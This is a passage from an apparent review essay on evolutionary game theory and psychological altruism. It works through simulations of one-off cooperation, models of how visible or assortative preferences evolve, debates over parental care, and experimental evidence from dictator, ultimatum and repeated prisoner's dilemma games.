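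About 84% of one-off encounters and 16% of repeated encounters produced a cue below 0, so an encounter with such a cue was probably, but not certainly, one-off. An agent that took every cue below 0 to mean "one-off" would be wrong 16% of the time.

In one set of simulations, only motivation evolved. The program gave agents the most accurate beliefs possible about whether an encounter was one-off or repeated, based on the cue and the true frequency of each type. Each agent inherited two probabilities of cooperating, one for encounters it believed were one-off and one for those it believed were repeated. These probabilities started near 0 and 1, the ideal values under the standard view. If that view were right, selection should have kept them there.

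Instead, the probability that agents cooperated despite believing an encounter was one-off rose sharply. With b = 3 and c = 1, it reached 87% when repeated encounters lasted five rounds on average and 96% when they lasted ten. Delton and colleagues then moved the bell curves further apart, so that this belief was wrong only 7% of the time. With an average of ten rounds, agents who held it still evolved to cooperate 47% of the time.

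An expected-value calculation shows why. Take the case with an average of ten rounds and a one-off belief that is wrong 16% of the time, and suppose the partner will play tit for tat. Defecting earns 3 in either type of encounter. Cooperating earns 20 if the encounter is repeated and 2 if it is one-off, so its expected payoff is

0.16 × 20 + 0.84 × 2 = 4.88.

Cooperating is better by 1.88, even though the belief is probably correct. In the first generation, some partners in repeated encounters would defect by mistake because they too had received a misleading cue. This would reduce the advantage to about 1.4, which still favors cooperation.

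Mistaking a repeated encounter for a one-off lowers the payoff by 17, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 1. If p is the chance that the encounter is repeated, cooperation is the better choice when 17p > 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. A chance of 7% is only slightly above this threshold, so selection for cooperation is weak, which probably explains why the rate settled at 47% instead of rising toward 100%.

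In the other set of simulations, motivation stayed fixed and only the belief threshold evolved. Agents always defected when they believed an encounter was one-off and always cooperated otherwise. They compared the cue with an inherited threshold, without calculating probabilities, and believed the encounter was repeated if the cue was higher. The average threshold began at 0, which made the two kinds of error equally frequent.

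The threshold moved down, so agents came to need much stronger evidence before they treated an encounter as one-off. With b = 3 and c = 1, they cooperated in about 60% of encounters that really were one-off and defected in only 1% of repeated ones. Given the two bell curves, these rates correspond to a threshold of about −1.25. An encounter with a cue at that threshold still has about an 8% chance of being repeated.

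Delton and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations of each kind, varying the benefit, the average length of repeated encounters, the share of one-off encounters and the reliability of the cues. One-off cooperation evolved over most of this range. It mainly failed where cooperation in repeated encounters would also fail, such as when the benefit was below 2 and repeated encounters averaged two rounds. It also survived in most cases when agents defected by accident 5% of the time and Grim replaced tit for tat, although it fell considerably when 90% of encounters were one-off.

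### Similar generosity with different causes

Both sets of simulations produced cooperation in one-off encounters without rewarding it. In the examples with b = 3 and a 16% error rate, agents whose motivation evolved would cooperate in roughly 89% to 97% of actual one-off encounters, assuming they always cooperated when they believed an encounter was repeated. Agents whose threshold evolved cooperated in about 60%. In both cases, an observer would see agents regularly helping strangers they will never meet again, but the first group helps even when they believe the encounter is one-off, while the second group usually helps because they have concluded that the partner will be back.

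The two kinds of agent would behave differently at a cue of −4, which leaves only about a 0.03% chance that the encounter is repeated. An agent from the threshold simulations would defect. An agent from the motivation simulations would still cooperate 87% or 96% of the time, because its inherited probability of cooperating is the same whenever it believes an encounter is one-off, however strong the evidence. Such a low cue occurs in only about one in 740 one-off encounters, so this difference in behavior has little influence on fitness.

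The proportion of one-off encounters also affected the two mechanisms differently. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in evolved motivation but 32% of the variation in the results of the threshold simulations. In the motivation simulations, the belief calculation already used this proportion, so less adjustment in motivation was needed. In the threshold simulations, evolution could adjust for the proportion only by moving the threshold.

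A self-interested planner could also produce some of this generosity. In the example above, a planner that knew the encounter had a 16% chance of being repeated would cooperate for the expected payoff of 4.88, without caring about the partner. It would defect if the cue were −4. Helping a partner one will probably not meet again is therefore weak evidence of concern, unless the helper is confident of getting nothing in return.

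In these simulations, retaliation made cooperation worthwhile, but agents also cooperated in encounters where no retaliation was possible. Every agent that cooperated in a one-off encounter earned 1 less than it could have. The tendency survived because it raised agents' average payoff across all encounters with similar cues. If every encounter became one-off but the cues didn't change, the existing agents would keep cooperating at first. Selection would reduce cooperation only over later generations.

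*Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* (Krasnow and Delton, 2016) explains this kind of gap by distinguishing the "deep logic" of selection from the "surface logic" of the psychology it produces. In one of the paper's examples, selection favored a taste for calorie-dense food when such food was scarce, and the taste persists where the food is plentiful and overeating is harmful. Generosity that evolved because it brought returns could likewise persist where it brings none.

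Delton and colleagues suggest that generosity may be a "bedrock feature of human nature" rather than a thin cover for self-interest. Their simulations support the idea that evolution can produce generous behavior that doesn't depend on an expected return, but they don't show that it produces concern for the recipient. The motivation simulations evolve each agent's probability of cooperating, which isn't tied to what the partner gains. If help stopped benefiting partners, these agents would keep providing it at the same rate.

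### The dispute over the simulations

Luke McNally and Colin Tanner objected in 2011 that the simulations left out hesitant and forgiving strategies. A hesitant player defects at first but may cooperate if the encounter continues, and a forgiving player resumes cooperation when its partner stops defecting. Delton and colleagues had let agents choose only between cooperating from the start and defecting forever, so an initial defection always ruined the relationship. If the relationship could recover, an agent would lose less by mistaking a repeated encounter for a one-off.

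The donation game shows how much this can matter. If an agent defects first and then copies its partner, it and a tit-for-tat partner take turns defecting, and with w = 0.9 the agent earns about 11. That is about 9 less than it would have earned by cooperating from the start, whereas constant defection would earn it 17 less. Cooperating first is now better only if the chance of a repeated encounter is above about 10%, so it is still better at 16% but no longer at 7%.

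In *Reply to McNally and Tanner* (2011), Delton, Krasnow, Cosmides and Tooby accepted that such strategies might weaken the effect, but held that selection would still push in the same direction. They added that a hesitant strategy couldn't represent the behavior they wanted to explain, because people in the experiments are often generous on the first move. The calculation supports them in the 16% case. But the direction of selection can change if partners are forgiving enough. Against a partner that overlooks a single defection, an agent can defect once, cooperate from then on, and earn

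3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21,

which is more than the 20 it would get by cooperating throughout. Initial cooperation then has no advantage even in an encounter that is certain to be repeated.

Matthew Zefferman's 2014 objection concerned populations in which defecting first was the better choice. Delton and Krasnow (2014) report in *An independent replication that the evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty explains* that Zefferman ran four sets of simulations, two of which reproduced the original result. The other two used a more complex mix of strategies, and one-off cooperation did not evolve. Zefferman concluded that explaining one-off cooperation requires cultural selection, in which socially learned norms compete and spread.

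Delton and Krasnow replied that their model predicts all four results. In the two sets where one-off cooperation failed, defecting was the best opening move even in a relationship that was certain to be long. An agent therefore lost nothing by mistaking a long relationship for a one-off encounter, so the risk of that mistake created no selection pressure for one-off cooperation. They pointed out that in their own simulations too, one-off cooperation failed to evolve where cooperation in long interactions also failed to evolve.

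This answers the charge that Zefferman's results contradict the model, but it also shows how much the model depends on the available strategies. One-off cooperation evolves as a by-product only if an initial defection puts enough future cooperation at risk. Delton and Krasnow also say they assumed reciprocity in long relationships and did not try to explain how it first evolved. They considered this reasonable because leading advocates of cultural selection assume it too.

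The more recent *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) challenges that assumption. It reports, from models and a behavioral experiment, that neither repeated interaction nor competition between groups reliably supports cooperation by itself. It identifies a class of strategies, called ambiguous reciprocity, that undermines cooperation in repeated interactions and that earlier models generally ignored. The working-paper version specifies that this result applies when players can choose how much to help, whereas Delton and colleagues gave their agents only two options in each round. If reciprocity can't become established when the amount of help can vary, it can't produce one-off generosity as a by-product either.

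Helping strangers could also have evolved in other ways. *Why humans might help strangers* (Raihani and Bshary, 2015) compares six explanations, one of which is uncertainty about how long an interaction will last. People might also help strangers to find good long-term partners, for example, or because groups whose members helped one another did better in competition with other groups. Of the six, only competition between groups leaves open the possibility that helping in an anonymous one-off experiment benefits the helper, and Raihani and Bshary say that this would need testing.

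## When selection does shape motives

Selection within a single game leaves an agent's motives undetermined only if those motives affect its payoffs solely through its own moves and the game produces few kinds of situation. Outside simple models, both conditions can fail. Other people may notice what someone cares about and treat them accordingly. For an agent that plays many different games, a single goal may be easier to use than a separate rule for each. A parent who wants their child to do well may also provide care more reliably than one who helps only to feel good. Economists and philosophers have used each of these points to argue that selection can favor concern for others.

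### When partners can see a motive

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, point out that a proposer may offer more to a responder who seems to dislike inequality than to one who seems to want only money. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money, but a reputation for disliking inequality can bring in more.

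Economists study such effects with the indirect evolutionary approach, which Güth and Yaari pioneered in 1992. The agents in Axelrod's simulations inherited their moves. In an indirect model they inherit preferences, and behavior follows from those:

1. Each agent inherits a utility function, such as its own payoff plus alpha times its partner's payoff.
2. Paired agents choose the moves that maximize their utility, given what they know or expect about each other.
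3. The payoffs from those moves, rather than the utilities, determine which preferences become more common.

An agent that cares about its partner aims at something other than its own payoff. It can still get a higher payoff than a selfish agent if partners who know what it wants treat it differently.

DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, illustrate this with a game that Bester and Güth analyzed in 1998. Two players, i and j, each choose an action, which we can think of as an amount of effort. Player i's payoff is

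u_i = a_i(kappa × a_j + m − a_i),

where a_i and a_j are the two efforts and m is a positive number that sets the scale. If kappa is positive, each player's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a joint project. If kappa is negative, the players get in each other's way, like two firms whose extra output lowers the price the other can charge.

Let kappa be 0.5 and m be 1. (Any other m multiplies the payoffs by m².) Two selfish players each choose an effort of 0.667 and earn 0.444. If both chose an effort of 1, they would earn 0.5 each, but a selfish player ignores how its effort benefits the other.

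A player that gives its partner's payoff a weight of alpha chooses

a_i = [m + kappa(1 + alpha)a_j]/2.

Suppose one player with an alpha of one third appears in a selfish population, and its partners can see its alpha. It works harder than a selfish player would. A selfish partner who knows this also works a little harder, because its effort has become more productive. The newcomer earns 0.446, slightly more than the 0.444 selfish players earn with one another. Its partner earns even more, 0.465, but selfish players rarely meet the newcomer, so their average stays close to 0.444 and the newcomer's preference spreads. Once everyone has an alpha of one third, each player earns 0.469, and a selfish mutant would earn only 0.465.

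The table gives these payoffs and the corresponding ones for a kappa of −1, where a negative alpha evolves.

| Pair of players | kappa = 0.5, alpha = 1/3 | kappa = −1, alpha = −1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish players | 0.444 each | 0.111 each |
| One player with this alpha and one selfish player | 0.446 and 0.465 | 0.120 and 0.090 |
| Two players with this alpha | 0.469 each | 0.094 each |

Possajennikov showed in 2000 that only one value of alpha is evolutionarily stable in this game, meaning that a population with that value resists every rare alternative:

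alpha = kappa/(2 − kappa).

To see where the formula comes from, suppose everyone has the same alpha and chooses the same effort, a. If one player commits to slightly more effort, its partner responds by changing its own effort by kappa(1 + alpha)/2 per unit. Each unit of the partner's effort is worth kappa × a to the player, so the response is worth kappa × a × kappa(1 + alpha)/2. When the player chooses its effort, it takes the partner's effort as given and leaves this response out. But it does count the direct benefit to its partner, kappa × a per unit of effort, which it multiplies by alpha. Its concern makes up exactly for the omission when

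alpha = kappa(1 + alpha)/2,

and solving for alpha gives Possajennikov's formula. The player cares about its partner and, without intending to, chooses the effort that serves its own payoff best.

With a kappa of −1, the same formula gives an alpha of −1/3. A spiteful player works harder to hurt its partner, and a selfish partner that sees this backs down. The spiteful player gains while it is rare, but when everyone is spiteful nobody backs down enough, and payoffs fall from 0.111 to 0.094. When motives are visible, selection therefore favors concern or spite depending on the game.

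In a single round of the donation game, they favor neither, because a player gets more by defecting whatever the partner does. A selfish player therefore defects even when it sees that its partner has an alpha of 0.5, and it gets 3 while the partner gets −1. A cooperator in this game benefits from being seen only if its preferences make its own move depend on its partner's.

Eddie Dekel, Jeff Ely and Okan Yilankaya allowed for such preferences in 2007 by letting every possible preference over outcomes evolve. They found that when players can see each other's preferences, a population is stable only if its members get the highest payoff that two players using the same strategy can both obtain, which in the donation game requires them to cooperate. The reasoning resembles what the economist Arthur Robson had called a secret handshake. Suppose a population of defectors contains a few mutants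 that like to make the same move as their partner. A mutant paired with a defector also defects and gets 0, like everyone else. Two mutants recognize each other, cooperate and get 2, so their preference spreads. The same reasoning undermines the stability of Possajennikov's alpha of one third, because players who have it earn 0.469 when they could earn 0.5.

These mutants cooperate because they like matching moves, and they would do so even if it didn't benefit the partner. So visibility can select for cooperation without selecting for a cooperative goal.

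Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, let players' preferences depend on their partner's preferences. A population can then consist of players who treat one another in some customary way and try to minimize the payoff of anyone with different preferences. Such a population is very stable, because any mutant does badly, whatever its preferences. The custom can be almost anything that gives each player more than it could secure on its own. In the donation game a player can always secure 0 by defecting, so a population could settle on cooperating only a tenth of the time, for an average payoff of 0.2. If people can see motives and punish unfamiliar ones, selection may maintain concern for others, but it can maintain a much less generous custom just as well.

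### Hidden motives and like meeting like

Possajennikov's alpha of one third is stable only if partners can see it. A selfish partner who can't tell that a newcomer has this alpha keeps choosing an effort of 0.667. The newcomer chooses 0.722 and earns 0.441, less than the 0.444 that selfish players get. In a population where everyone has an alpha of one third, a selfish mutant that nobody recognizes earns 0.473 while the others earn 0.469. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* likewise finds that only selfish preferences are stable when players don't know each other's preferences.

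Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found a more general result for when preferences are hidden and pairing is random. Stable behavior must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs, meaning no player could raise its own payoff by changing only its own move. If any such change would lower the player's payoff, the behavior is stable. Mutual defection in a single round of the donation game meets both conditions.

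This result describes how players behave and shows less about their motives than it may seem to. An agent whose alpha is below c/b still defects in a single round, so selection there can't remove weak concern for the partner. Agents must act as if they were selfish, whether or not they are.

An occasional clear view of a partner's motives can do more to destabilize behavior than constant vague hints. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a very small chance of seeing a partner's preferences perfectly can destabilize behavior that would be stable if preferences were hidden. But Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if what players observe is almost uninformative, every equilibrium in which a change of move would lower a player's payoff remains stable, however often they observe it.

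Even completely hidden motives can affect payoffs if agents with the same motives tend to meet. Alger and Weibull measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, s, which is the chance that someone with a rare preference is paired with someone else who has it. If pairing is random in a large population, s is 0. If two siblings each copy their preferences from a randomly chosen parent, someone with a rare preference has a sibling who shares it half the time, so s is 0.5. Alger and Weibull consider positive values common because people often interact with relatives, neighbors and others who share their culture or religion.

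Consider a few cooperators among defectors in a single round of the donation game. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability s, so it earns s × b − c on average. Defectors almost never meet a cooperator and earn about 0. Cooperation spreads if

s > c/b,

which is Hamilton's rule with s in place of relatedness. With b = 3, c = 1 and an s of 0.5, cooperators earn 0.5. No one has to recognize anyone else's motives, since the cooperators benefit simply from being paired with one another more often.

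Alger and Weibull then asked which preferences selection favors when almost any preference can arise. Their answer is a type they call *homo moralis*, which maximizes

(1 − d) × own payoff + d × own payoff if the partner made the same move.

The degree of morality is d. An agent with d = 0 is selfish, and one with d = 1 considers only what would happen if everyone acted as it does, a test that Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's categorical imperative. They show that selection favors a d equal to s. In a population with that degree of morality, a rare mutant can at best match the residents' payoff. Selection works against pure selfishness whenever s is positive and payoffs depend on what others do, except where selfish agents behave the same way as agents whose d equals s.

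In the donation game, *homo moralis* cooperates if d exceeds c/b, and a partner-valuer cooperates if its alpha exceeds c/b. The two types make the same moves, so selection in this game cannot favor one over the other.

A partner-valuer and a *homo moralis* can act differently when two friends are trying to meet. Each friend gets 2 if both go to the park, 1 if both go to the café, and 0 if they go to different places. One knows that the other is already on the way to the café. A partner-valuer goes there too, since this is better for both. For a *homo moralis* with a d of 0.6, going to the café is worth 1, while going to the park is worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it goes to the park and both get 0. Its motive is moral in Alger and Weibull's sense but doesn't include concern for the friend's welfare. Pairing like with like can lead selection to favor unselfish behavior in one-off encounters,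 and a cooperative goal is one of several motives that can produce that behavior.

### One goal or many rules

In most indirect models, every agent maximizes some utility function. DiGiovanni and colleagues added agents that don't maximize anything and always take the same action, which is the simplest kind of context-bound rule. These agents compete with planners that have an alpha and work out their best response to each partner. The model assumes that players know each other's preferences and know when a partner will stick to a fixed action.

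Possajennikov's caring population is less stable if planning doesn't lower a player's payoff. In the game with a kappa of 0.5, for example, everyone has an alpha of one third, chooses an effort of 0.75 and earns 0.469. A mutant that always chooses 0.75 earns the same, so it can become common by chance. A selfish planner earns 0.465 with a caring partner but 0.473 with one that always chooses 0.75. Once about half the population follows the fixed rule, selfish planners earn more than everyone else and can spread.

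If planning reduces an agent's payoff even slightly, the caring population isn't stable even in this weak sense. An agent that always chooses 0.75 does better than the planners because it makes the same moves without that loss. When such agents are common, a lower fixed effort gets a higher payoff against them, and this remains true until effort reaches 0.667, which is the best reply to itself. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this fixed action is the only stable strategy in their model of a single game, so selection removes both concern for the partner and selfish planning.

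The result can change when agents play several games, because an agent with fixed actions needs a different action for each game to do well, whereas a planner can use the same alpha in all of them. To model this, DiGiovanni and colleagues penalized agents for each parameter they used. A rule with two different actions incurs the penalty twice, while a planner incurs it once, for its alpha, plus a small fixed penalty of 0.00001 for planning.

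In the simulations, populations of ten agents played two versions of the effort game for thirty rounds of evolution. In each round, an agent usually switched to the strategy that did best against a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally to a random strategy. In one set, kappa was 0.5 in one game and −0.5 in the other. Without a penalty per parameter, most populations ended up with the low payoffs of selfish play. With a penalty of 0.0015 per parameter, populations converged on planners with a nonzero alpha for all five mixtures of the two games tested.

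The size of that charge makes sense if the two games are equally common, in which case the stable alpha is about 0.15. Among planners with this alpha, an agent with the best fixed action for each game would earn about 0.0014 more on average, before any charges are subtracted, because it could commit to its actions and the planners would adjust to them. But it has one more parameter than they do. Selection favors the pair of rules if the charge for that parameter is below about 0.0014, and the planners if it is above.

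Whether the planners are kind depends on the games they play. When 90% of encounters had the negative kappa, the evolved preferences led to nearly the lowest payoffs of any population compared. A minority of intense encounters could also determine how agents behaved in all the others. When one game had a weakly positive kappa (0.05) and the other a strongly negative one (−0.75), agents became spiteful even if they played the second game only a small part of the time. Likewise, occasional games with large benefits from working together could lead agents to show concern for their partners even in mildly competitive games.

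Variety didn't favor planners when the games were very similar, because one fixed action was good enough for both. Nor did it when one game made up only one encounter in 20,000, because the benefit of adapting to such a rare game was smaller than even the tiny penalty for planning.

DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty per parameter (0.0015) might look unrealistically large, since it is 150 times the penalty for planning (0.00001). They reply that an agent develops its ability to plan once but has to learn a new rule for each context and recognize when to use it. This is plausible for animals that already plan for other purposes, but for a simple organism, developing the ability to plan could carry a far larger penalty than a handful of rules. DiGiovanni and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning might give such preferences to AI agents trained together, to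 the extent that the training tasks satisfy the model's assumptions.

The penalty per parameter explains why planners might replace rules, but not why they would care about anyone else. A selfish planner also has a single parameter, an alpha of zero, and incurs the same penalty as a caring one. Alpha moves away from zero in these simulations because partners can see it and respond. If preferences were hidden and pairing were random, selection under the same penalty would favor selfish planners.

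DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players know each other's preferences. They call this assumption substantive, since players often have reasons to mislead others about what they want. They defend it with earlier work showing that, under certain conditions, players who meet repeatedly can learn each other's preferences. But players can learn preferences from behavior only if different preferences lead to different behavior. In a long match with a tit-for-tat partner, selfish players who plan ahead make the same moves as players who value their partner's welfare.

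### Parental care and reliability

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed another way for selection to favor concern. They considered human parents, who need to look after their children for many years and presumably do so because of what they want. A parent might want the child to do well as an end in itself. Or the parent might be a hedonist, who ultimately wants only pleasure and the avoidance of pain, but who feels good when the child does well and bad when it does not. A parent might also have both kinds of motive.

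Sober and Wilson argued that evolution could have produced a parent's concern for their child about as easily as hedonism, and that this concern would take no more energy to maintain. They thought the main difference was reliability. A parent who directly wants the child to do well doesn't need the additional connection between the child's welfare and the parent's own feelings that must work properly for a hedonist to help.

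Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, examines the argument by spelling out what a hedonistic parent would have to believe. One kind of parent expects to feel bad later if it doesn't help. Another already feels bad because the child needs help, and believes that helping will stop the feeling. In both cases, the desire to help is instrumental.

Sober and Wilson doubted that a parent's distress would always follow the belief that the child was in trouble, or be strong enough to outweigh competing pleasures. Stich replies that the same doubts apply to fear. Evolution could have given us a direct desire to take protective action whenever we believe we are in danger, but it gave us an emotion instead, one that has to be much stronger at the sight of a tiger than at the thought of a stubbed toe. Stich argues that evolution could have done the same for parental care.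 He also credits the philosopher Edouard Machery with pointing out that a parent who directly wants to help has other ultimate desires too, so evolution would still have to make the desire to help strong enough to outweigh them.

Sober and Wilson also argued that two motives are more reliable than one. If concern and hedonism each led a parent to help 90% of the time, and failed independently, the parent would help 99% of the time. Stich accepts the general point but notes that backups also have disadvantages, and evolution often does without them. People have only one heart, for example. Sober and Wilson gave no reason to think that the benefits of a second motive for parental care would outweigh its disadvantages.

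Stich takes their argument from learning more seriously. Suppose a hedonist looks after a child in the belief that helping will make him feel better, but he repeatedly feels no better. If he can learn from experience, he may give up that belief and stop helping. A parent who wants the child to do well doesn't depend on that belief. Stich calls this argument powerful and original, but thinks it assumes that the hedonist's belief is an ordinary one that evidence can overturn.

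People also have belief-like states that evidence hardly affects, which Stich calls sub-doxastic. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, speakers rely on grammatical rules that they can't consciously inspect. Someone may have a completely mistaken theory of these rules and still speak normally. If "I will feel bad if I don't help my child" were such a state, disappointing experiences wouldn't remove it, and a hedonistic parent would help as reliably as one who cares about the child directly. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out the possibility that parents are hedonists.

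This reply works better for one of Stich's hedonists than for the other. The parent who firmly believes that failing to help will hurt can avoid the pain only by helping. The parent who is already in distress believes only that helping will end it. Even if that belief is firm, the parent might discover that a drink or a walk ends the distress with less effort. To make this parent help reliably, evolution would also have to prevent it from learning about easier forms of relief. Direct concern for the child avoids this problem, so it keeps some of the advantage that Sober and Wilson claimed for it.

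The philosopher Armin Schulz defended them in 2011, arguing that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and that the others don't establish everything Stich concludes. In 2016 Schulz added an argument based on the effort of making decisions. An egoist has to work out how helping would serve its own interests, while an agent that simply wants to help can often decide faster and with less attention. But Schulz recognized that the same pressure could produce helpers that respond by reflex, or that reciprocate without any concern for the other. The advantage of fast, easy decisions counts against selfish calculation, but it favors a simple rule even more than a cooperative goal.

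Schulz and Gualtiero Piccinini narrow the claim further in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (2018). They argue that a desire to help others at least partly for their sake is adaptive if it is reliably useful from one generation to the next, so that individuals don't need to learn it. Parental care fits this well, because a child's survival contributes to its parents' fitness in every generation.

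The evidence for this evolutionary argument is thin. In *Altruism*, a review of Sober and Wilson's *Unto Others*, Sesardic (1999) calls the argument original but a "fragile conjecture", since so little is known about the physical basis of beliefs and desires. Sober and Wilson nevertheless preferred it to psychological experiments such as Batson's, which they thought were inconclusive. In *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism*, Rosas (2002) finds this inconsistent because both kinds of evidence rely on the same everyday assumptions about how beliefs and desires lead to action. Anyone who trusts those assumptions in the evolutionary argument has no good reason to reject them in the experiments.

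The argument about children is harder to extend to cooperation partners. A parent's fitness depends on the child's welfare even if the child can never return the help, but a player's fitness in a repeated game depends on the partner's welfare only while the partner can respond. A self-interested planner therefore raises its fitness when it stops helping a partner that can't respond, while a hedonistic parent that stops helping a child lowers its own.

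Reliability can still matter if planners misjudge their partners. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and the chance of another round is 0.9. A planner that wrongly believes its tit-for-tat partner can't respond, and so defects throughout, earns 3 instead of 20. If it made this mistake in 2% of its matches, it would lose an average of 0.34 per match. A partner-valuer with an alpha of 0.5 would avoid the loss because it cooperates whether or not it expects retaliation. A copier would also avoid it, because it has no expectations that could be wrong. Such errors can lead selection to remove self-interested planning, but they don't determine whether concern or copying replaces it.

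### What a single game with hidden motives lacks

A cooperative goal can spread by selection only if it does better than both selfish planning and simple rules. Concern for the partner can beat selfish planning if partners see it and respond in ways that benefit the agent, if agents with similar motives tend to meet, or if the agent's fitness depends on the partner's welfare even when no return is possible. Rules become less competitive when an agent faces many different situations and each new rule is a substantial burden. A species that lives in small groups of relatives, shares many kinds of work and finds it hard to hide feelings could meet most of these conditions.

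A repeated donation game with fixed rules, random partners and hidden motives meets none of these conditions. Partners respond only to moves. An agent with an unusual motive is no more likely than anyone else to meet another who shares it. The agent has no stake in a partner who can't respond, and one rule covers every situation the game produces.

Selection in such a game can even allow malice. Against a tit-for-tat partner, with the values above, cooperating throughout gives both players 20, while defecting throughout gives the agent 3 and the partner −1. An agent with an alpha of −0.8 values cooperation at 20 − 0.8 × 20 = 4 and defection at 3 + 0.8 = 3.8, so it cooperates in every round and earns the same payoff as an agent that values its partner's payoff. If the partner could no longer respond, this agent would lower its own payoff by up to 0.8 to lower the partner's by 1.

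## What people and animals do when retaliation is removed

In the ultimatum game, the responder can reject a low offer and leave both players with nothing. In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money with an anonymous recipient, who cannot reject the split. A self-interested player would offer enough to avoid rejection in the first game and keep everything in the second. Comparing the two games therefore gives a rough idea of how much people's generosity depends on the recipient's power to reject an offer.

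### Offers to people who can't refuse

In *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994) ran both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. When the players received real money, the outcomes of the two games differed significantly, so fairness alone couldn't explain the offers. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998) report in *Dictator game giving* that 79% of dictators in the experiment's $10 version still left the recipient some money, and 20% left half. The most common gift was $3.

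The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* combines 96 average offers from ultimatum games with 144 from dictator games, played in about 30 countries. After a correction for publication bias, the estimated average offer is 42.6% of the money in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse, and 30.6% in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot. Removing the power to refuse lowers offers by about 12 percentage points, but most of the generosity remains.

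The estimated drop in offers is larger in more economically developed countries. In the least developed country in the sample, estimated offers are 42.5% with a veto and 36.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. In the most developed, they are 38.3% and 20.6%. Experiments in poorer countries more often took place outside laboratories, where dictators tend to give more, but dictators' offers were still lower in more developed countries when the analysis accounted for this.

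A self-interested planner could account for the 12 points but not for the remaining 30%. A partner-valuer could account for the 30%, but only with a further assumption. In the dictator game, each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar and brings the recipient a dollar, so c/b is 1. Under the simple utility formula used so far, a dictator with an alpha of 0.5 keeps all $10 and one with an alpha above 1 gives it all away, so neither gives $3. To explain a gift of $3, we have to assume that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has several, or that dictators are following a norm about sharing. A dictator who keeps everything may still care about the recipient enough to, for example, pay $1 to give them $3.

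Dictators' generosity also depends on details that don't change anyone's payoff. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1994 that when even the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what, about two thirds of dictators gave nothing and fewer than 6% gave half. They took this as evidence that people give largely because of what others will know. Bolton and colleagues tested the idea directly and found that being observed by the experimenter had no effect. They attributed the differences between studies to context, including the wording of the instructions. Either explanation is a problem for the view that each person brings the same alpha to every situation.

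### The last round

In a repeated game with a known end, neither player can retaliate for what the other does in the final round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what people do as that round approaches. Undergraduates at New York University played 20 or 30 matches, with a new random partner each time. Each match lasted four or eight rounds, and the players knew which.

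Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the easy version, a player who defected alone got 63 and the partner got 22. In the difficult version, these payoffs were 87 and 5, so defection was more tempting and being exploited was worse. The table shows how often people cooperated in matches 16 to 30, once they had some experience.

| Version | First round | Last round |
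|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 19.5% | 3.2% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Easy, four rounds | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 88.2% | 3.0% |

First-round cooperation varied greatly between the versions. Last-round cooperation was between 4% and 10% in the first 15 matches, but fell close to zero in every version as people gained experience.

Players increasingly used what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. They cooperated until the partner defected or they reached some round they had in mind, and defected from then on. In the easy eight-round version, 57% of players' move sequences fitted this pattern in the first match and 89% in the last.

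The best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round 7 is to start in round 6, and the best reply to that is to start in round 5. If both players reason this way back to round 1, they never cooperate. Actual players shifted toward earlier defection, but slowly. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation was still close to 90% after 30 matches.

Of the four agents, the self-interested planner fits best, as long as it is unsure what its partner will do. A copier that starts by cooperating would never defect first, so two copiers would cooperate to the end. A partner-valuer might defect in the last round, depending on its alpha. In the easy version, if it cooperates with a partner who is about to defect, it loses 17 points and the partner gains 24, so it will cooperate only if its alpha is above 17/24 (about 0.71). If the partner is about to cooperate, it loses 12 points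 and the partner gains 29, so an alpha above 0.41 is enough. Experienced players had good reason to expect defection, so the 3% figure suggests that few of them had an alpha above 0.71, but we can infer little from it about how many had an alpha of 0.3.

Someone might defect in the last round of a repeated game because the partner can no longer retaliate, or because they would like to cooperate but expect the partner to defect. Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments designed to separate these explanations. Both found that people had cooperated mainly for strategic reasons.

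Not everyone behaves this way. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017), in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round matches over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier as people gained experience, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40% of the players sustained it by never defecting first, even when this substantially lowered their earnings. They had plenty of time to learn what they could gain by defecting, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But their behaviour doesn't show that they wanted to help their partners, because someone who copies their partner's last move would also never defect first, and neither would someone who follows the rule "don't be the one who starts it".

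### Generosity after long and short games

If cooperation can become a habit, people who have just spent time in a setting that rewards it should be more generous afterwards, even toward someone who can't respond. Peysakhovich and Rand tested this in *Habits of Virtue* with 96 people at a Harvard laboratory.

In the first stage, everyone played about 50 rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. For one group, the chance of another round with the same partner was 7/8, so matches lasted eight rounds on average. For the other group it was 1/8, and most matches ended after a single round. The second group also had a slightly larger temptation to defect. As intended, most people in the first group learned to cooperate and most in the second learned to defect. Cooperators earn more, so the second group started with extra money so that wealth wouldn't explain any later difference.

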